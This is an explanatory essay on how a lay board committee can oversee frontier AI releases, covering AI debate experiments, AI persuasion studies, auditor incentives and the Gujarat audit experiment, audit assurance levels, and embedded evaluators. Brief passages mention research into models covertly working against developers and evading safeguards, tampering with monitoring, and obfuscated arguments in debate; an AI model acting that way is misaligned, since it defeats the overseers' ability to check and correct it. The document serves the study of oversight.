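The first objection applies to the committee, but the second doesn't, because the committee's decision is binding. Both designs could still help the committee. Kantrowitz's list of accepted and challenged claims would stop members wasting time on points nobody disputes. Pamuk's jurors could also ask about value judgements hidden in the evidence, such as the safety team's decision to count ambiguous answers about a virus as harmless.

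### Expert witnesses in court

Ordinary courts have much more experience of lay people judging experts. The leading American case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. It suggested that they ask:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and has done so
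- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- how often the method gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The test requires a lay judge to assess the science before a lay jury does. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that he didn't know what his colleagues meant by "falsifiability", and suspected that some trial judges wouldn't either. A survey of 400 state judges, published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001, supports his suspicion. Only about one in twenty judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

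Experiments on how people apply these ideas are also discouraging. In 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave Florida judges descriptions of a study, which in some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence, except among those with some scientific training. In a similar experiment that McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez published in 2009, people eligible for jury service rated a study lower when it had no control group, but not when its flaws were subtler.

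In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert could fix this by explaining the flaw. They found that hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, good or bad. This is a serious problem for any plan to have experts argue, because if the members end up doubting everyone, whichever side benefits from doubt will win.

Courts have two other procedures that may help. One is for the judge to appoint an expert. American federal judges can do this, but a survey published in 1993 found that only about a fifth of them ever had. In the best-known example, in 1996, a judge handling thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question. A court-appointed expert doesn't depend on either side for her fee, but the judge still has to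 choose her well.

Australian courts developed the other procedure, which lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then give evidence together, so the judge can ask both the same question and they can question each other. Most judges who have used it like it, but that doesn't prove it makes judges more accurate.

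### Experiments with debates

In a real trial, researchers usually can't tell whether the judge got the science right. Experiments can measure this with questions whose answers the researchers know. AI researchers have run most of the recent experiments because of a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The three hoped that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

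The first results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. Selected quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not clearly help.

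In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added a round of rebuttals and gave judges five minutes. Judges got 72.2% of the questions right with the arguments and 74.8% without them, which wasn't a significant difference.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar questions but made three changes. The judges could see only short quotations from the story, chosen by the debaters. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though this slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team.

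The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

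In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems but still hid the story from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, because it helped the honest side more.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and added subjects such as mathematics, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note that without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

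Part of the benefit of debate may come simply from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge answering hard questions was right 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing two who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7% after a debate.

None of these judges started with a strong opinion about the stories. Later experiments are closer to the situation of board members, who usually start with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about Covid-19. Among those who held mainstream beliefs, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy reduced it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The benefits were smaller for sceptics, though debate made them less overconfident.

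Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after a consultancy.

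| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the story | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% (one consultant) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges | Knowledge of Covid-19 research | 64.2% (before the debate) | 71.1% |
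| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |

The last row is the closest to the committee's problem, and its result isn't very encouraging. The judges began below 50%, which is worse than chance. The two highest accuracies in the table, 84% and 88%, come from experiments where the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't seen, and software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. Debate there gave judges information they lacked. The committee could already have all the test logs and still lack the skill to assess them, and the evidence that debate helps with that is much weaker.

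Even a hearing with 84% accuracy would be only slightly more informative than one independent expert's report. The committee initially thought the model had a 9% chance of a serious flaw, or odds of 1 to 10. If a hearing gives the right answer 84% of the time whether or not there is a flaw, a verdict that there is one multiplies those odds by 5.25 (0.84/0.16), which raises the probability to 34%. One independent expert's report raised it from 9% to 29%.

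The experiments also suggest how a panel should reach its verdict. Carro and colleagues found that combining the judges' separate votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups of judges discussed the question after the debate, accuracy didn't improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after). In panels of identical AI judges, requiring a consensus made the verdicts worse.

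Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, she had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer her final reasoning. A rule requiring one more round would prevent both kinds of early stop.

### When the better persuader is wrong

The main objection to debates is that the more persuasive side may win even if it is wrong. AI strengthens this objection because either side could get help from a system that persuades better than any person.

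*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity.

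AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The findings about accuracy are more worrying for a committee. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner, human or AI, had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that won't help a committee that votes the same week.

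Supporters of debate can fairly reply that nobody in these conversations argued for the other side. The experiments are closer to consultancy, where a skilled deceiver does the most damage. Michael and colleagues found that humans, who were more skilled than GPT-4, made judges more accurate than GPT-4 did in debates (84% against 78%) but less accurate in consultancies (74% against 80%). If both sides have equally good help, each can point out the other's false claims.

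This reply assumes that the honest side can find the mistake and explain it to a lay person. One way this can fail is through what AI researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose the company's case has 200 technical steps, and the head of safety is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step fails. If the chief executive challenges her to name the step, she will look evasive. Researchers have designed debate rules to deal with this problem, but have mostly studied them in theory.

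The opponent must also know more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the committee shouldn't expect the same benefit from appointing one of its own members as devil's advocate.

### A hearing for the committee

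The hypothetical committee has to decide whether the model has a serious flaw that three more months would fix. Its adviser thinks it does, but the professor the chief executive invited disagrees. Everyone accepts that fixing the flaw, if it exists, would cut the chance of a serious failure by 0.2 percentage points. The threshold for delay is 0.1 points, so the members should delay if they think the flaw is more likely than not to exist. A hearing could run as follows.

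1. *Fix the questions.* Two weeks before the hearing, the committee writes down its threshold and no more than three factual questions. One might be: "Does the version we plan to release have this flaw?" Each member privately records how likely she thinks it is.

2. *Choose who argues.* The head of safety argues for delay, since she believes in it and knows the model. The chief executive picks an engineer to argue for release, and may call the professor as a witness. Both sides get the same access to the model and the same budget for outside help. The adviser has already taken a position, so she appears as a witness for delay. The committee's computer scientist chairs the hearing and asks what technical terms mean.

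3. *Disclose the evidence.* Each side lists every relevant test it knows of, including any that somebody stopped early, and every witness's pay, shares and ties to the company. Both sides also declare any promises they have made to each other. If a side can't explain why a result is missing, the members assume that it was bad for that side.

4. *Find the disagreement.* The experts meet without the chief executive and write one page on what they agree about, what they dispute, and which test result would settle it. If somebody could run that test within two weeks, the committee should postpone the hearing and wait for the result.

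5. *Exchange claims.* Each side submits at most ten numbered claims in 1,000 words, with the evidence for each, and the other side accepts or challenges every claim. Both may use AI to prepare, but the limits apply however they wrote the text, and neither may give the members an AI system to chat with.

6. *Argue.* The experts sit together, answer the same questions and question each other. They get equal time and at least two rounds. If a member changes her mind, she explains why, and both sides may reply before she votes.

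7. *Write the verdicts.* Before any discussion, each member writes down how likely the flaw is, which piece of evidence mattered most, the best point on the other side, and what result would change her mind.

Suppose the five members write 20%, 35%, 55%, 60% and 70%. The median is 55%, so the committee should delay. The members can then discuss their reasons. Anyone who changes her figure should name the evidence that changed her mind, so that nobody gives way just because she is outnumbered.

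A member who leaves the hearing with no idea whom to believe should write down the figure she started with, perhaps 9%. Writing 50% would treat her confusion as strong evidence of a flaw. Keeping the starting figure helps the chief executive, whose side could win by making the hearing hard to follow. The committee can reduce that advantage by ruling that it will give no weight to a disputed claim if his engineer can't explain it well enough for the members to restate it.

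## Hiring auditors or building a public testing body

A hearing can help the committee choose between two interpretations of the evidence, but somebody still has to check the evidence itself. Suppose the company says a filter on the new model blocks requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. The head of safety's own team built the filter, and the committee's adviser can't spend weeks trying to break it alone. So the committee decides to hire an external auditor, an outside body that uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and controls.

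An audit is also a credence good. One auditor may attack the filter for three months and another for three days, and both may report that it works. The members can't tell from reading the reports which one is better, and if nothing goes wrong afterwards, they may never find out.

### How sellers behave when buyers can't judge

Experts seem to treat informed buyers differently. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

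They then ran an experiment on what keeps sellers honest, in which 936 students played customers and sellers in groups of eight for 16 rounds. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could see which. A major treatment fixed either kind of problem and cost the seller 6 points. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. The customer gained 10 points, minus the price, if the treatment worked. The seller posted a price for each treatment, and the customer then decided whether to buy or walk away.

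The researchers varied four conditions:

- Liability: the seller had to give a treatment that worked.
- Verifiability: the seller could charge only for the treatment she had actually given.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: customers could choose among four sellers.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the groups achieved.

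| | Neither liability nor verifiability | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Without it, no combination of the other three got even halfway to the maximum. Competition lowered prices and increased sales, but customers often bought treatments that didn't work.

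In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one earns 4 either way, so she has no reason to cheat, and sensible customers should insist on prices like these. But only about 4% of sellers' prices gave equal profits on both treatments. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one.

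A fixed audit fee has the same problem. If the committee pays $1 million for an audit that costs $800,000 to do properly and $200,000 to do badly, the auditor makes four times the profit by doing it badly. A detailed invoice would help only if the members knew what work was needed to audit the filter.

The experiment probably makes reputation look more useful than it would be for the committee. The students learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, whereas the committee may wait years to learn whether an audit missed something. Liability was also unrealistically reliable, because the game's rules prevented sellers from giving a treatment that didn't work. In real life, someone has to discover a bad audit and prove that it was bad, and no auditor could pay for a failure that costs $1 trillion.

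Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, but the committee can't tell which auditors would do the same.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter is faulty. An auditor would find the fault 70% of the time if it existed, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time if it didn't.

In 100 such cases, 20 filters are faulty, and the auditor gives 6 of them a clean report. The other 80 are sound, and 76 of them get a clean report. So 6 of the 82 clean reports are wrong, and a filter with a clean report has about a 7% chance of being faulty, down from 20%.

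Now suppose the auditor suppresses half of its adverse findings to keep the company as a client. It passes 7 of the 14 faulty filters it would have reported, which brings the clean reports on faulty filters to 13. It also suppresses 2 of its 4 false alarms, which brings the clean reports on sound filters to 78. A filter with a clean report now has a 14% chance of being faulty (13 out of 91).

| Auditor | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
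|---|---|
| Finds 70% of faults, reports everything | 7% |
| Finds 70% of faults, suppresses half of its adverse findings | 14% |
| Finds 90% of faults, reports everything | 3% |
| Finds 90% of faults, suppresses half of its adverse findings | 12% |

The committee would do better with the less skilled auditor that reports everything it finds than with the more skilled one that suppresses half. This is encouraging for lay people, since they have much more influence over an auditor's incentives than over its skill.

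A company can get the same effect with honest auditors. If three auditors work independently and each find 70% of faults, but the company shows the committee only the most favourable report, a clean report again leaves a 14% chance of a fault. So the members should ask how many auditors the company approached and what happened to the other reports.

When an auditor suppresses half of its adverse reports, the ones it releases are just as informative. The chance of a fault given an adverse report is 78% with or without suppression (7 out of 9, or 14 out of 18). The committee should therefore take bad news seriously even from an auditor it considers too friendly with management.

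### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

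The old system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants told the researchers that they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors with good reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't profit from accurate reports.

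The researchers left half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week.
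4. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney gas) as just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. When independent staff measured the same group of plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% of readings in that range, and the independent figure was 14%. So the auditors became much more honest, though they still misreported some of their results.

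Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the version of the study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. This matters because a more accurate report is useful only if somebody responds to it, and the plants presumably expected the regulator to punish them.

Duflo and colleagues also tested the alternative of more government inspections. Doubling inspections from about two a year to four produced more citations for violations, but didn't significantly reduce pollution in the preliminary results. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

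The experiment introduced random assignment, better pay and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Judgements are also harder to check than smoke measurements. A second team could repeat the auditor's attacks on the filter, but would find it harder to verify the auditor's opinion that the company has a good safety culture. And Gujarat had plenty of qualified auditors, whereas only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer.

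Even so, a board committee could copy most of the scheme. It could choose the auditor itself, fix the fee before the work starts, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. It could also compare the fee with independent estimates of what a careful audit costs, since low fees were an obvious warning sign in Gujarat.

Repeating some tests also makes liability more practical. Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million in future business by hiding a fault. If it pays a penalty only when the fault causes a disaster, and the chance of that is 1%, the penalty must be more than $100 million to deter it. If instead a second team repeats a fifth of the tests, and has a 70% chance of finding the fault when it repeats the relevant test, the chance of exposure is 14% and a penalty of just over $7 million is enough.

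### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for describing these differences in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing more of them.

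They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the developer's overall risk. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the public version of a model is well protected, while employees use an unfiltered version with access to more tools. A company might also protect its website well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, easy to steal. Or it might change the filter a week after the auditor leaves.

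The four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. They aren't safety ratings, so a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's controls are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, mostly testing the model from outside | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | The company's documents may not match what it does, and the auditor takes most of its statements on trust |
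| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some internal access and staff interviews | The auditor repeated some of the company's tests and checked that it followed its own rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | The company probably isn't hiding a major training run or a serious gap in safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
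| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought auditors could reach AAL-2 by early or mid-2026 with enough investment. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

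An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. None of this is much money to the invented company, for which a three-month delay costs $1 billion. Time is a tighter constraint, because an AAL-2 audit takes months. If the committee commissions one when the chief executive asks for a release, the audit itself may cause the delay they are arguing about. Having the auditor start while the company is still training the model would be much cheaper.

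The levels also help members interpret an auditor's report. Suppose a three-week AAL-1 audit finds no evidence that the filter is faulty. If the chief executive then tells the committee that auditors have confirmed the company's safety processes, that claim would need at least an AAL-2 audit to support it. Members can notice the overstatement without knowing how to test a filter.

### Evaluators inside the company

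In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, external auditors with continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
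- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Its work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a model will find it awkward to report later that the model is still broken.

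Depending on the task, assessors can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. This is a big improvement on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whose researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

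The limits are also substantial. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones has an interest here too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

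Some of these restrictions may be justified, since an outsider who copied a model's weights could do great harm, but lay overseers can't easily tell which ones are. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes about access. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they say auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

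This problem arose within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If an auditor told the hypothetical committee the same thing about the filter, the members should keep their original 20% estimate of a fault, or raise it if they think the company is more likely to restrict access when it has something to hide. They shouldn't use the 7% figure, which applies only after a completed audit.

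Published agreements should state who pays and what the auditor may publish. Stan Ventures reports that in earlier outside testing, OpenAI paid assessors with money or subsidised computing power, regardless of the results. OpenAI also reviewed their drafts to remove confidential or risky information. Fixed payment removes the most obvious incentive to report good results, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's new arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, and Apollo is due to produce two reports.

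Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to bring them in without being legally required to. But he argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI's announcement links the terms to the White House accord, which calls only for an independent external assessment.

Anthropic's pledge was the stronger starting point, but the same questions apply to whatever terms it agrees. METR had earlier reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. METR praised the report's rigour but warned that its own review practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game them. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this kind of cooperative arrangement could catch mistakes much better than deception.

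Permanent access carries the risk that evaluators start to think like the people they work beside. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Its examiners worked inside the big banks, and staff told him that many had become too deferential. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and it tries to prevent this by moving each one on after at most seven years.

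### Who picks, pays and dismisses

Rules on who controls an auditor's job may matter as much as rules on what the auditor examines. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million in a year for the audit and slightly more for consulting. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the collapse in 2002, took the choice of auditor away from management and gave it to independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can bar them.

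Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Current and proposed arrangements for AI differ a lot on these points.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry. But a developer that can choose among certifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the legal defence would have strengthened that reason. It would also have weakened liability, the remedy that worked best in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

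California's AB 1405, a more modest proposal from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. AI companies would still have hired their own auditors. In Gujarat, certification alone didn't stop auditors from selling favourable reports, so a register would probably do little unless somebody also checked the auditors' work.

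The European Union has gone furthest towards having the overseer hire the experts who evaluate AI models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself if that information isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to a model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. These powers took effect in August 2026. An expert appointed this way doesn't depend on the developer for the next contract. However, the AI Office is likely to evaluate only a few models, and the EU's code of practice otherwise leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators.

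Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies based it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf.

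The comparison with FINRA leaves out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet set out what the new authority could do to a member that ignored it.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
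|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Chance | Central pool | The people running the scheme |
| US company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors; the oversight board can bar the firm |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | The developer; the attorney general can withdraw approval |
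| AB 1405 (2025 version) | The company | The company | The company |
| EU AI Act, official evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Planned Standards Authority | Probably the developer, from a certified list | Probably the developer | Probably the developer; the authority could withdraw certification |

The industry's own guidance leaves developers a lot of freedom. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, says developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which could justify either a very thorough audit or a very brief one.

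The hypothetical committee could adopt the rule for company accounts without waiting for a law and hire the auditor itself, for a fixed term of perhaps three years that management can't shorten. The company would still pay, but the people whose work the auditor criticises would no longer decide on its next contract. This fails if the committee just approves the firm that management recommends, which is tempting when four of its five members can't compare the candidates.

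### Building a public testing body

Governments can avoid some of these problems by employing the experts themselves. A public testing body doesn't need a developer's business, and it works for the overseer from the start. It can also use secret intelligence that a private auditor may not be allowed to see, for instance about how foreign states carry out cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues report that both bodies found safety problems in pre-release tests, and that developers then fixed them. This is evidence that public bodies can attract people skilled enough to find problems the companies missed.

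But both bodies have depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. If a tester can lose access by being too critical, it has some of the same incentives as an auditor who wants another contract, even though the developer pays it nothing. So legislators who create a testing body should probably give it a right to test models, as the EU has done.

A public body may also train researchers and then lose them to the companies they were testing, because a frontier developer can pay a good researcher many times a civil service salary. Those who plan to leave may be too lenient with a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A cooling-off period before staff can join a developer reduces this risk, but also makes the job less attractive to the people a public body most needs.

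This is one form of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A public body can also become too responsive to the politicians who fund it. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when their governments changed the institutes' priorities. Elected governments are entitled to do that, but a public tester's reports can then reflect what politicians wanted tested.

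The American Congress once had its own experts for this kind of work at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office. The office explained technical questions and set out policy options without recommending one. It could be useful precisely when the executive had its own view. In 1984, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon, which was promoting such a defence, demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review the paper and then stood by Carter's work.

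Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. A new Republican majority had promised to cut spending, and critics complained that the office's reports took too long and that it favoured Democrats. A body that takes two years to write a report would be of little use for frontier AI, where a model can be obsolete in months. But the closure left legislators more dependent on experts who worked for someone else.

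An overseer needs some expertise of its own to hire auditors well, so hiring auditors and building a public testing body are not entirely separate options. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments can supply all the expertise, capacity and speed the job needs. A small public body could leave most of the testing to private auditors while choosing them, setting their fees and repeating a random share of their work. This is roughly what the researchers did in Gujarat.

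A public testing body could pay for its work with a levy on developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and those companies can't reduce their bills by choosing a more lenient inspector. A hostile legislature could still abolish the body, as Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment.

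## Giving a lay board information and powers it can use

An auditor's report is useful only if the committee receives it and can act on it. The hypothetical committee can veto any release, but if its members hear about a model only from the managers who want to release it, they will nearly always approve.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, an overseer and a manager both try to find out which of several projects is best. If the overseer finds out, she picks the one she wants. If only the manager finds out, the overseer accepts his proposal, because it is probably better than doing nothing and much better than choosing blindly.

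A board that can only accept management's account has formal authority but no real authority. If the committee and its adviser can judge one release in ten for themselves, they have real authority over only that release, even though their formal authority covers all ten.

When an overseer gains real authority, managers have less reason to investigate because they expect to be overruled. Suppose the committee's own best option is worth 100 to it, management's preferred option is worth 70, and an option that nobody understands is worth nothing. If the committee never learns what the options are worth, management learns it 80% of the time, and the committee's average result is 56. If the committee learns it 10% of the time, management tries a tenth less hard and learns it 72% of the time, and the average falls slightly, to 55. If the committee learns it half the time, the average rises to 64,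 even though management learns it only 40% of the time.

So a serious check is worthwhile, but a token one can be slightly worse than none. The drawback is probably smaller for a frontier model, since the company has to study the model anyway to sell it.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal authority as a board can have. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, answered to no shareholders, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

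Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

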